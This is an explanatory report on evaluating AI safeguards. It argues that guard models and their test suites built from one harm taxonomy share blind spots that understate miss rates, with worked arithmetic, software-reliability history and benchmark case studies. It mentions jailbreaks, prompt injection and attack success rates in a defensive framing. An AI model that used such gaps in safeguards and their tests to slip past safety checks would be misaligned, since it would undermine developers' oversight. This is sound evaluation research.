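# When safety test suites inherit the blind spots of the defenses they test

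## How safeguards and their tests are built from one list of threats

Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add safeguards to stop the models from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. They use a test suite, which is a collection of prompts, tasks and grading rules, to check whether a safeguard works, and they often publish the scores. Sometimes a team builds the safeguard and the test suite from the same list of harms, source of examples and stock of known attacks. If the team overlooked a harm when it built the safeguard, the test suite is likely to miss it too, and the safeguard scores better than it should. A blind spot is a type of threat that a safeguard usually misses, that a test suite does not contain, or, in the worst case, both.

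### The main safeguards and the main tests

Refusal training is the safeguard users notice most often. The developer trains the model on harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a tougher version called adversarial training. Developers also create jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse) and train the model to resist them. They rate the method as effective but add that robustness problems persist.

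A guard model is a classifier, separate from the main model, that labels prompts, responses, or both as safe or unsafe. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one in use. When the classifier detects that someone has asked Claude Fable 5 to do a restricted biology task, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability.

Unlearning uses specialised algorithms to suppress a model's knowledge of, for example, biological hazards, so that even a successful jailbreak reveals little of use. According to Bengio and colleagues, current algorithms can be fragile and can unintentionally affect the model's other abilities.

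Tests come in three main kinds. A red team is a group of people, or an automated system, that plays the attacker and searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. Developers can save those prompts as a red-team set and run them on later models. A guard-model benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, labeled harmful or harmless, that anyone can use to score a classifier. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could give serious help with, say, biological weapons or cyberattacks, and it is a natural check on unlearning. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, because testers with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws. Testers who work from the same list of threats as the safeguard's builders can miss flaws even with ample access and resources.

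### One list, two branches

Suppose a team wants a guard model for a chatbot. It starts with a taxonomy, a structured list of the harms it has decided to consider. The list has ten categories: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, drug dealing, self-harm, hate speech, harassment, child sexual abuse, privacy violations and disinformation. The team gives the ten definitions to a language model, the generator, and asks for 2,000 prompts per category. Half are harmful, and half are harmless but use similar words, such as a novelist's question about a fictional swindle. The team trains the guard model on these 20,000 prompts.

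To test the safeguard, the team returns to the same list and has the same generator write 100 new harmful prompts and 100 new harmless ones for each heading. The team checks that none of them appears in the training data. This makes the test "held-out", meaning that its examples were not used in training, although they come from the same source as the training examples.

The guard model lets through 50 of the 1,000 harmful test prompts, a miss rate of 5%. It also blocks 30 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 3%. The team publishes both figures.

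Nobody on the team thought of wildlife trafficking, so their list has no heading for it, and neither the training prompts nor the test prompts include a request for help getting rare parrots past customs. The guard model may still catch such requests, since smuggling parrots is a little like smuggling drugs, or it may miss nearly all of them. The team publishes a miss rate of 5% whether the model misses 10% of wildlife trafficking requests or 95%. A larger test with ten thousand prompts per heading would make the 5% figure more precise but still wouldn't cover wildlife trafficking.

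Omitting a threat from only the safeguard or only the test distorts the measurement less than omitting it from both. If an outsider with a different list had written the test, it might have included wildlife trafficking, and the team would have learned from a poor result what to fix. The error in the published figure depends on how common the omitted requests are and how badly the guard model handles them.

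The example still lacks a grader, the person, model or rubric that decides whether a response was harmful. For a test of prompts alone, the team can rely on the labels that came with them. Once it puts the guard model in front of the chatbot and tries jailbreaks on the whole system, it needs a grader to judge the answers. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful only if the guard lets the exchange through and a judge finds that the response meets the attacker's harmful aim. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate, the equivalent of a miss rate for a guarded model. The survey separately reports the share of attacks that merely get past the guard.

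A low attack success rate can therefore come from a strong defence or a lenient grader. If the team gives its grader the ten headings as a rubric, a red-teamer could happen to ask about wildlife trafficking and get a full, useful answer, and the grader could still mark it harmless.

Some real pipelines look much like this one. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model whose makers finalized their list of policies before generating any prompts. They split the resulting 1,259,451 prompts into 1,227,290 for training, 21,710 for evaluation and 10,451 for a final test. Their list is far longer than ten headings, with 2,940 subcategories, and its harmful side includes a general catch-all. That should close many gaps inside the listed areas, though a generator can presumably fill a catch-all only with harms it tends to produce. The makers write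 that coverage is "bounded by taxonomy resolution". They also tested the model on seven outside benchmarks, which supply their headline scores. On these, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

Using more models to generate examples does not remove this limit. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a set of guard models for AI agents, used 74 open-source language models to write pairs of risky and benign examples. Using so many models should vary the wording a good deal, but each one worked from a written definition of a risk, so none would have been given a risk that nobody had defined.

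### Contamination and gaming are different problems

Contamination usually means that test items were in the training data. The hypothetical team checked for duplicates, so it has no contamination. It has a different problem, which the standard remedy for contamination, keeping the test private, would not fix.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) uses the word more broadly. It distinguishes five routes by which information can reach a model and distort its score, and concludes that a private held-out test closes only one of them. In another, which resembles the circularity in the example, "the item is new, but the template is not," and the training data contain so many items of the same pattern that the model can skip the reasoning the test was supposed to measure. The invented guard model probably benefits from this too, because its training and test prompts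 came from one generator and share that generator's typical phrasing.

Angulo and colleagues propose altering test items in ways that should not matter, such as changing names or numbers, and reporting how much the score changes. For a guard model, this would expose a dependence on phrasing, but not the omission of wildlife trafficking from the list of threats. They are concerned with information that reached the model when it should not have, whereas wildlife trafficking is missing from both the training and test prompts, so comparing the two sets would not reveal the omission.

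Contamination and shared blind spots can look the same in test results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a comparison of ten guard models, reports a 57.2% drop in performance on novel prompts and suggests contamination as a possible cause. That may be right, but a guard model that had never seen a test item could also do worse on novel prompts if it was trained on the same categories and styles of prompt as the public benchmarks.

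Gaming means raising a score on purpose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) attributes some contamination to practitioners who add benchmark items to their training data to climb a leaderboard. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, treats contamination as a strategic game among developers. It argues that the incentives matter more than whether any one developer contaminates its data willingly.

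Circularity requires no such motive. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic evaluation of written reports, notes that when one language model both writes a text and scores it, the score may come out too high, and that this "may not be deliberate". The invented team acted in good faith throughout, but its score still gives no information about the eleventh harm.

### Four things that a safeguard and its test can share

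A safeguard and its test can share categories, examples, attack methods and graders. Sharing any one of these can give both the same blind spot.

Categories are the headings of the taxonomy or, for unlearning and dangerous-capability tests, the threat model, which sets out who might cause a harm, by what steps, and where an AI system would help. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow. The researchers took its 16 categories of harm from SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, and considered the availability of benchmark datasets when they chose a taxonomy. Their test suite later included attack prompts from SALAD-Bench.

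Examples are the prompts themselves, or the source they come from. *HaloGuard 1.0* used a generator that imitated the style of existing prompts, including some from the published training portions of benchmarks. Excluding the evaluation portions guards against contamination, but a training set in the style of a benchmark may still give a guard model an advantage on that benchmark.

Attack methods are techniques for getting past a safeguard, such as role-play or instructions hidden inside a document. Kasundra and colleagues included simulated attacks on AI agents in their guard model's training data, and they also devised the attack scenarios for an in-house test of agents. Their model detected attacks in that test with an F1 of 0.95, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses attacks or raises false alarms. The best rival scored 0.80, and most of the others scored below 0.35.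 We can't tell from the scores alone whether the rivals are that much weaker on agents, which few of them were designed for, or whether the guard model had an advantage because the same team trained it and devised the test.

A grader can repeat a safeguard's mistakes when both use the same model or follow the same rules. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of AI models against their developers' published rules of behaviour, focused on cases where a developer's model judged its own answers. If such a model misreads a rule, it can break the rule and then approve the result.

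A team can share some of these and not others. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, trained guard models for the bank JPMorgan Chase partly on synthetic prompts, but tested them only on real queries with human labels. The test for their detector of prompt injection (instructions meant to hijack what a model does) had 467 safe queries and 114 unsafe ones. Real queries are much better than synthetic ones for testing whether a guard model has merely learned the quirks of a generator. They may not reveal a missing category of attack, however, because the people responsible for the application supplied the initial definition of an attack, and a gap in that definition could have affected the human labels too.

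### Why teams share them anyway

The most obvious reason to build a safeguard and its tests from the same list of threats is cost. Lakara and colleagues describe human annotation as expensive, slow, and often infeasible at the scale training requires. Once a team has paid for a taxonomy and a working generator, another thousand test prompts cost very little, while an independent test requires new people and a new list.

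Comparability is a second reason to share one list of threats, though sharing makes the tests less independent. Kasundra and colleagues found that existing datasets and guard models define their categories in incompatible ways, so comparing them category by category is unreliable. They instead used two coarse yes-or-no questions, whether the content is harmful and whether it is an attack. If every tester wrote a new list of harms, the tests would together cover more harms, but it would be hard to tell which of two guard models was better at stopping fraud.

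Developers also want to know whether a model follows the policy they wrote, and a test of that should be based on the policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the company's rules for model behaviour "a shared framework for training, evaluation, and governance". Using a test suite built on those rules, OpenAI measured 72% compliance for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic has published a list of the harms that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent. Without such a list, a tester might count as a failure something the developer had decided to allow.

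Tests built from the same list of threats as the safeguards can still find regressions in areas the list covers. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations, which cover areas within its own Usage Policy, on Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The same evaluations would have had no prompts for a harm that the policy's writers never considered.

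## The arithmetic of a shared blind spot

If a guard model's builders and testers both overlook wildlife trafficking, the published miss rate can be too low. The size of the error depends on how closely the gaps in the test match the gaps in the safeguard. Software engineers worked out most of the mathematics for this between 1985 and 2000, while studying how much more reliable a critical system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, becomes when it runs several separately written programs instead of one.

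### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a thousand. If the failures are statistically independent, one version's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that another fails on it, and any two versions fail together on one input in a million.

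In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

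Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures, estimates that about 127 inputs would have caused two or more programs to fail together if failures were independent.

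About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, handled the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults turned up at both universities. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

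The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that the program was small, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

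Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). Their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and the UCLA programmers were also students. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent. Even unrelated faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included Kelly had meanwhile collected the same kind of data from 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

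The reply seems convincing on the narrow point that nobody can assume independence. It leaves open how large the effect is elsewhere, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. They also responded to the claim that systematic testing would have caught the shared faults, and their response applies directly to test suites. They argued that if programmers are likely to make an error, people who write test data are likely to make it too. Their evidence for this was thin. It came from one study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the joint failures.

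AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. Even when two faulty programs came from different agents, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs.

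Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures to ambiguity in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had thought was not at fault. According to Shape of Code, no known published study isolates the effect of sharing a specification. This gap matters for AI safeguards because a shared taxonomy plays much the same role as a shared specification.

Separate versions still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues had every possible trio of programs vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that trios of Knight and Leveson's programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. The trios would have been even more reliable if their programs had failed independently.

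### Why separate work fails in the same places

Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined all the programmers who might take on a job and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose programs would fail on input x. Later writers call θ the difficulty function.

Now pick two programmers at random. On a given input their programs fail independently, each with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives:

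P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. The first term, (E[θ])², is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance can't be negative, so even if the programmers never meet, their programs fail together at least that often, and more often if some inputs are more difficult than others.

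Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. In one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and in another with probability 0.6. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. If the coins were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. The actual probability is 0.26, because one coin landing tails makes it more likely that the conditions favour tails.

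The gap is small because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. Safety-critical programs handle most inputs perfectly and do badly on a few, which makes the gap much larger. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and the rest have difficulties between 0.1 and 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but they do so 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often.

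Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Cov, the covariance, is positive when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a reason to choose deliberately different methods, but Littlewood and colleagues warned in their 2001 review that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

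### Two ways of looking for faults

In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the argument about writing programs to checking them. Suppose procedures A and B have probabilities θA(i) and θB(i) of missing fault i. Assume that, for any given fault, whether one procedure finds it does not affect whether the other does. Then the probability that both miss a randomly chosen fault is higher than it would be if their misses were independent across all faults if and only if the covariance of θA and θB is positive, and lower if and only if the covariance is negative.

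When the same procedure is run twice, the covariance becomes the variance of θA. Unless every fault is equally hard to find, this variance is positive, and the second run will find fewer new faults than independence predicts.

The paper includes data from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students searched for faults by reading code and 36 by running tests. Researchers had planted eight faults in each of two programs. In one program the covariance was −0.038, so one round of each method would leave 17.9% of the faults undetected, compared with the 21.7% that independence predicts. One of that program's faults escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the code readers.

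In the other program the covariance was slightly positive (0.004), and one round of each method would leave 19.9% of faults undetected instead of the predicted 19.4%. Mixing the methods still beat repeating either one, since two rounds of code reading would leave 23.5% and two rounds of testing 28.2%. Because the data come from sixteen faults and student volunteers, they are more useful for illustrating the formula than for showing what is typical.

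### The true miss rate and the measured one

A safeguard and its test suite also give a developer two chances to deal with a threat. The safeguard may block it, and if it doesn't, the test may reveal the failure. The work on software does not cover this case, and the derivation that follows is this report's own extension of the covariance result.

Divide all the harmful requests that a safeguard will face into types. For each type, let w be its share of the requests, d the safeguard's miss rate on it, and c its coverage, the probability that the test suite includes it. The true miss rate is the average of d, weighted by the shares:

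true miss rate = Σ w·d = E[d]

Assume that the suite represents each type it includes in proportion to its real share. A type then makes up an amount of the suite proportional to w·c, and the measured miss rate is:

measured miss rate = Σ w·c·d / Σ w·c = E[c·d] / E[c]

By the definition of covariance, E[c·d] = E[c]·E[d] + Cov(c, d). Dividing by E[c] gives:

**measured miss rate = E[d] + Cov(c, d) / E[c]**

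Once a team has written a suite, each type is either in it or not, so c is 1 or 0 and the formula is exact. When c is between 0 and 1, the formula gives the expected number of misses divided by the expected number of test prompts, which is close to the average result if the suite contains many types.

The sign is the reverse of the one in the software papers because c is the chance that the test includes a threat, not the chance that it omits one. A negative covariance between c and d therefore means that the test tends to omit threats that the safeguard tends to miss, so the measured rate is too low.

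Take a guard model that faces three types of harmful request:

| Type of request | Share of requests (w) | Miss rate (d) | Coverage (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.3 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Wildlife trafficking | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |

The true miss rate is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.132, or 13.2%. The suite includes only fraud and cyberattacks, so it measures (0.012 + 0.030) / 0.9 = 0.047, or 4.7%. The formula gives the same difference between the two rates. The covariance is 0.042 − 0.9 × 0.132 = −0.0768, and dividing it by 0.9 gives −0.085.

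Now suppose the suite had a coverage of 0.9 for every type. The covariance would be zero, and the suite would measure a miss rate of 13.2% on average. Both suites cover 90% of harmful requests overall, so readers can't tell from that figure alone whether a team's measured miss rate is roughly right or too low by a factor of nearly three.

Leaving out a threat does no harm if the safeguard handles it as well as the others. If the guard model missed only 5% of wildlife trafficking requests, the true rate would also be 4.7%. Experiments are needed to show whether real safeguards generalise that well. There is reason to expect a negative covariance, because a threat missing from a shared list has neither training prompts nor test prompts.

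A test suite can also make a safeguard look worse than it is in ordinary use. If the suite included all three types but only half the fraud prompts it should, it would measure 18%, because it would have too few easy requests. A red-team set made up mostly of difficult prompts can have the same effect.

The types in the formula can be much narrower than a taxonomy's headings. A suite may have plenty of fraud prompts but none that involve forged invoices, or none that use role-play. Averaging over a heading hides such differences. When Littlewood and colleagues grouped the railway faults into two classes and treated all faults in a class as equally hard to find, they estimated that two rounds of code reading would miss 20.7% of them. When they treated each fault separately, the estimate was 24.4%.

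Improving the safeguard can make the relative error worse. Suppose the team works on cyberattacks, which the test covers, until the guard model misses only 2% of them. The safeguard does improve, with the measured rate falling from 4.7% to 2.0% and the true rate from 13.2% to 10.8%. But the true rate is now 5.4 times the measured one, up from 2.8 times.

### Larger tests and determined attackers

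Adding more prompts makes the measured rate more precise but doesn't correct the error caused by the shared blind spot. With 900 harmful prompts, a measured rate of 4.7% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 6.0%, and with 90,000 the interval narrows to about 4.5% to 4.8%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why a confidence interval doesn't help here. The paper treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying quantity, which testers should define by stating what counts as success, which harmful requests attackers make and how often, and under what conditions. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in which test prompts are picked, but not for picking them from the wrong population. In the example, 4.7% is a good estimate of the miss rate on fraud and cyberattacks, and becomes wrong only when the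 team presents it as the miss rate on harmful requests in general.

Even 13.2% applies only to an average mix of requests. Someone who wants help with wildlife trafficking succeeds 90% of the time, and so does an attacker who would accept any of the three harms and looks for the easiest. If the team published the miss rate for its worst category instead of the average, it would still report only 10%, the figure for cyberattacks.

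The team also can't use the formula to correct its score, because the covariance depends on the miss rate for the threat it left out. It can set limits if it knows what share of requests falls outside the suite, though that share is hard to find out. With 10% outside, the true miss rate must lie between 4.2%, if the guard model blocks all of those requests, and 14.2%, if it blocks none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a classifier's accuracy in the same way, into a part for situations with enough data and a part for situations without.

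### Asking a second team

An obvious approach is to have a second team write its own list of threats and see how far the two lists overlap. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then make another catch and see how many of the fish have marks. If the catches contain n1 and n2 fish and n2 includes m marked ones, the estimated total is:

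estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

A smaller overlap suggests a larger population, with more fish left to find. The method would use the overlap between the two teams' lists to estimate how many types of threat exist.

The method works if each team's finds are a random sample of all the threats. But suppose that 200 types of threat exist, and both teams pick from the same published list of 50. One team picks 40 types at random and the other picks 30. They can expect 40 × 30 / 50 = 24 types in common, which gives an estimate of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Between them they have found 46 types, so the estimate implies that four remain, when 154 do. The method has correctly estimated the length of the list. If the teams had drawn at random from all 200 types, they could have expected an overlap of six, which gives an estimate of 200.

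Two teams can run into this problem without sharing a document. Suppose that 50 of the 200 types are familiar and 150 are obscure, and that each team has a 0.7 probability of thinking of any given familiar type and a 0.1 probability of thinking of any given obscure one. The teams work separately, and each finds 50 types on average. They can expect to have 26 in common, more than twice the 12.5 expected if all types were equally easy to think of. The estimate comes to 96, less than half the true number. This is Eckhardt and Lee's result again, with threats that are hard to think of in place of inputs that are hard to program for.

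If teams instead agree to search in different places, their findings overlap little, so the estimate comes out too high, though they may well find more threats.

A second team may not make the measured miss rate more accurate either. If it writes new prompts for fraud and cyberattacks, it will also measure about 4.7%, and the developer can report that two teams got the same result.

Language models that help both teams think of threats could create the same dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes are correlated, especially among more accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as judges were all wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. These studies measured wrong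 answers, not overlooked threats, but models that share so many mistakes probably don't have very different blind spots.

Agreement among such models can't expose the errors they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for errors by checking whether models contradict themselves, and notes that a consistent shared error produces no contradiction. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error common to all the judges from their scores alone.

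### Estimating the unseen from a single sample

The Good–Turing estimate needs only one sample to estimate the share of future cases that will belong to types not yet seen, which is the figure needed for the limits of 4.2% and 14.2%. It is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. If many types have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared at all.

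Suppose a team draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from a chatbot's real traffic and sorts them by type. Thirty of the requests are each the only one of their type in the sample. The team estimates that 30 / 1,000, or 3%, of future harmful requests will belong to types missing from the sample.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) bounds the error of this estimate. With N independent draws from one distribution, the error is at most 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N), with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, that is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 requests and about 1.6 for 100,000. The bound covers unfavourable cases, so the error should usually be smaller, but an estimate of 3% from a modest sample is still weak evidence.

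Good–Turing estimation fails for test suites because it assumes independent draws from one distribution. A team that writes 100 harmful prompts for each of ten headings has no heading that appears only once, so its estimate of the unseen share is zero whether the ten headings cover every harm or half of them. As with capture-recapture, the team has learned only about the list it sampled from.

Real traffic is a better source, but the team has to pick out the harmful requests first. If it uses its guard model to find them, the sample will miss most of the wildlife trafficking requests, because the guard model classifies them as harmless. Human reviewers may do better if they also look at unflagged traffic and don't work from the same ten headings.

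The estimate also depends on how types are defined. Pal and colleagues point out that merging categories can only shrink the estimated unseen share. They started with 14 activities in data from wearable motion sensors, then divided these by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement until they had 78 categories. The estimated blind spot grew with each division. A team that files a request about smuggling parrots under "trafficking", with hundreds about drugs, would not count it as a type seen only once.

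## Harm categories that both the safeguard and the test leave out

The hypothetical guard model missed wildlife trafficking because one team wrote a list of harms and used it for both the model and its test. Real developers often start from a list someone else published, and benchmark writers may start from the same one. A single omission can then end up in several safeguards and their tests.

### What 210 safety benchmarks look for

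*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each one tests for, using a grid that risk managers call the Rumsfeld matrix. The grid classifies risks by awareness (whether people are conscious of the risk) and understanding (whether they have evidence about it or have confirmed how it goes wrong).

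| Kind of risk | Meaning | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | People are aware of the risk and have evidence of how it occurs | 170 |
| Known unknown | People expect the risk but do not yet fully understand it | 33 |
| Unknown known | Theory or earlier research describes the risk, but safety testers rarely look for it | 5 |
| Unknown unknown | Nobody foresaw the risk | 2 |

Most of the 170 use fixed prompts, such as a stored set of jailbreaks, or templates that swap one demographic group for another to measure bias. The 33 include GPTFuzz, which automatically searches for new versions of attacks researchers already understand. The "unknown knowns" include familiar machine learning problems, such as a model losing accuracy on data unlike its training data. One of the last two is LLMArena, which puts several models together and can reveal herd behaviour that tests of a single model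 would not show.

The split is less damning than it looks, because anyone who writes a fixed test has to think of the risk first, and once a benchmark has exposed an unforeseen risk, the next benchmark for it counts among the 170. Yu and colleagues also reviewed only the tests and did not check whether safeguards have higher miss rates on the risks that benchmarks omit.

Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the benchmarks, or 34%, include an explicit statement of the risks they leave out. They recommend that every benchmark include one, and give the example of a jailbreak benchmark documented as having no attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Such a statement doesn't change the score, but it gives readers a starting point for estimating what share of real requests falls outside the test. However, benchmark authors can only list the gaps they know about.

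### A standard list of twelve hazards

MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, designed its safety benchmark AILuminate as a common standard for the industry. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covers twelve hazards agreed on by a working group that was open to anyone but made up mostly of researchers and engineers. Five of the hazards can lead to physical harm: violent crime, sex crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, self-harm (including suicide), and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas. Nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property usually do not. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections, are harmful only in some settings.

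Three suppliers wrote prompts in the role of either a naive or a knowledgeable user. The naive user asks outright for something harmful. The knowledgeable user knows a little about safeguards and adds misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other secret for grading.

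The grade depends on the share of a system's responses that violate the standard. A share of 0.1% or less earns an "Excellent". For the other grades, MLCommons compares the system's share with a reference, the worse score of the two best-performing small models with relatively open weights. Up to half the reference is "Very Good", up to one and a half times is "Good", up to three times is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". A weakness common to most models therefore does little to lower a grade. For example, a system that responds harmfully to 5% of the prompts is "Good" if the reference is also 5%.

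The secret set makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it can't reveal a missing hazard because it covers the same twelve categories as the practice set. Translating the test doesn't add hazards either. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports that v1.1 added French, but MLCommons applies the same safety policies in every language it supports.

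Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover bias, environmental impact, expert attackers or inaccurate medical advice. Although health advice is in one of its twelve categories, a response with specialised advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and the guidelines tell human raters not to judge whether the advice is accurate. A chatbot could therefore recommend a dangerous dose and still pass if it also suggested checking with a doctor.

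Wildlife trafficking is more ambiguous. It is a nonviolent crime, so a response that helped with it would presumably count as a violation, but the definition's examples cover only personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. The suppliers had to spread their prompts evenly over the hazards and the two types of user. MLCommons also checked the prompts for variety, but its published criteria set no quota for particular crimes, so the benchmark could have 2,000 prompts on nonviolent crime and none on wildlife trafficking.

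### Guard models built on benchmark categories

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes small guard models that run on an ordinary processor. The researchers, led by the Brazilian company Quickium, merged AILuminate's twelve hazards into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too few public examples to train on. They had Llama Guard 3, a larger guard model from Meta, label about 97,000 prompts, and trained the small models to reproduce its labels. The researchers left out elections because they considered that part of the standard unstable.

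Their test set had 6,802 prompts, taken from AILuminate and other public sources. The team dropped 441 of these because their original labels fitted none of the seven training categories. The dropped prompts included 24 from AILuminate about elections. The test therefore left out harms that the training categories had also left out.

One of the small models let through 1,319 of the remaining 5,761 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 22.9%. If it had blocked all 441 dropped prompts, the rate would have been 21.3%, and if it had let them all through, 28.4%. The miss rate depends only on whether the model blocks a prompt, not on the category it assigns, so the team could have kept the 441 for this measurement. Dropping the election prompts is defensible, since the team had decided that elections were outside the guard's scope. The team also reported how many prompts it dropped, which readers need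 to calculate these bounds.

A guard model can fail to recognise a harm even when its categories include it. Every model did badly on harmful advice, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues had defined more broadly than AILuminate does. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and a network with 4 million both had F1 scores of about 0.20. They conclude that they defined the category badly, and they may be right, since advice on committing a crime also fits under the crime itself. But the small models learned from Llama Guard's labels and would have inherited its mistakes, so the failure they share with it is weaker evidence against the category than the same failure in models trained separately.

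Benchmarks can also influence which harms a safeguard's builders consider. The ServiceNow researchers chose their taxonomy partly for the benchmarks available, and in *AprielGuard* they call such datasets essential for checking that their approach works. They do not say that they rejected any harm for lack of a benchmark. Still, a developer who covers a harm that no public benchmark includes has no public score to show for it, and while few guard models cover that harm, others have little reason to create a benchmark for it.

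The same report compares the researchers' model with gpt-oss-safeguard, a competing OpenAI model that classifies text by whatever policy the user supplies. It has no default policy, so the researchers gave it their own taxonomy. Using one list for both models makes the comparison fairer within those categories, but neither model had instructions about anything outside them.

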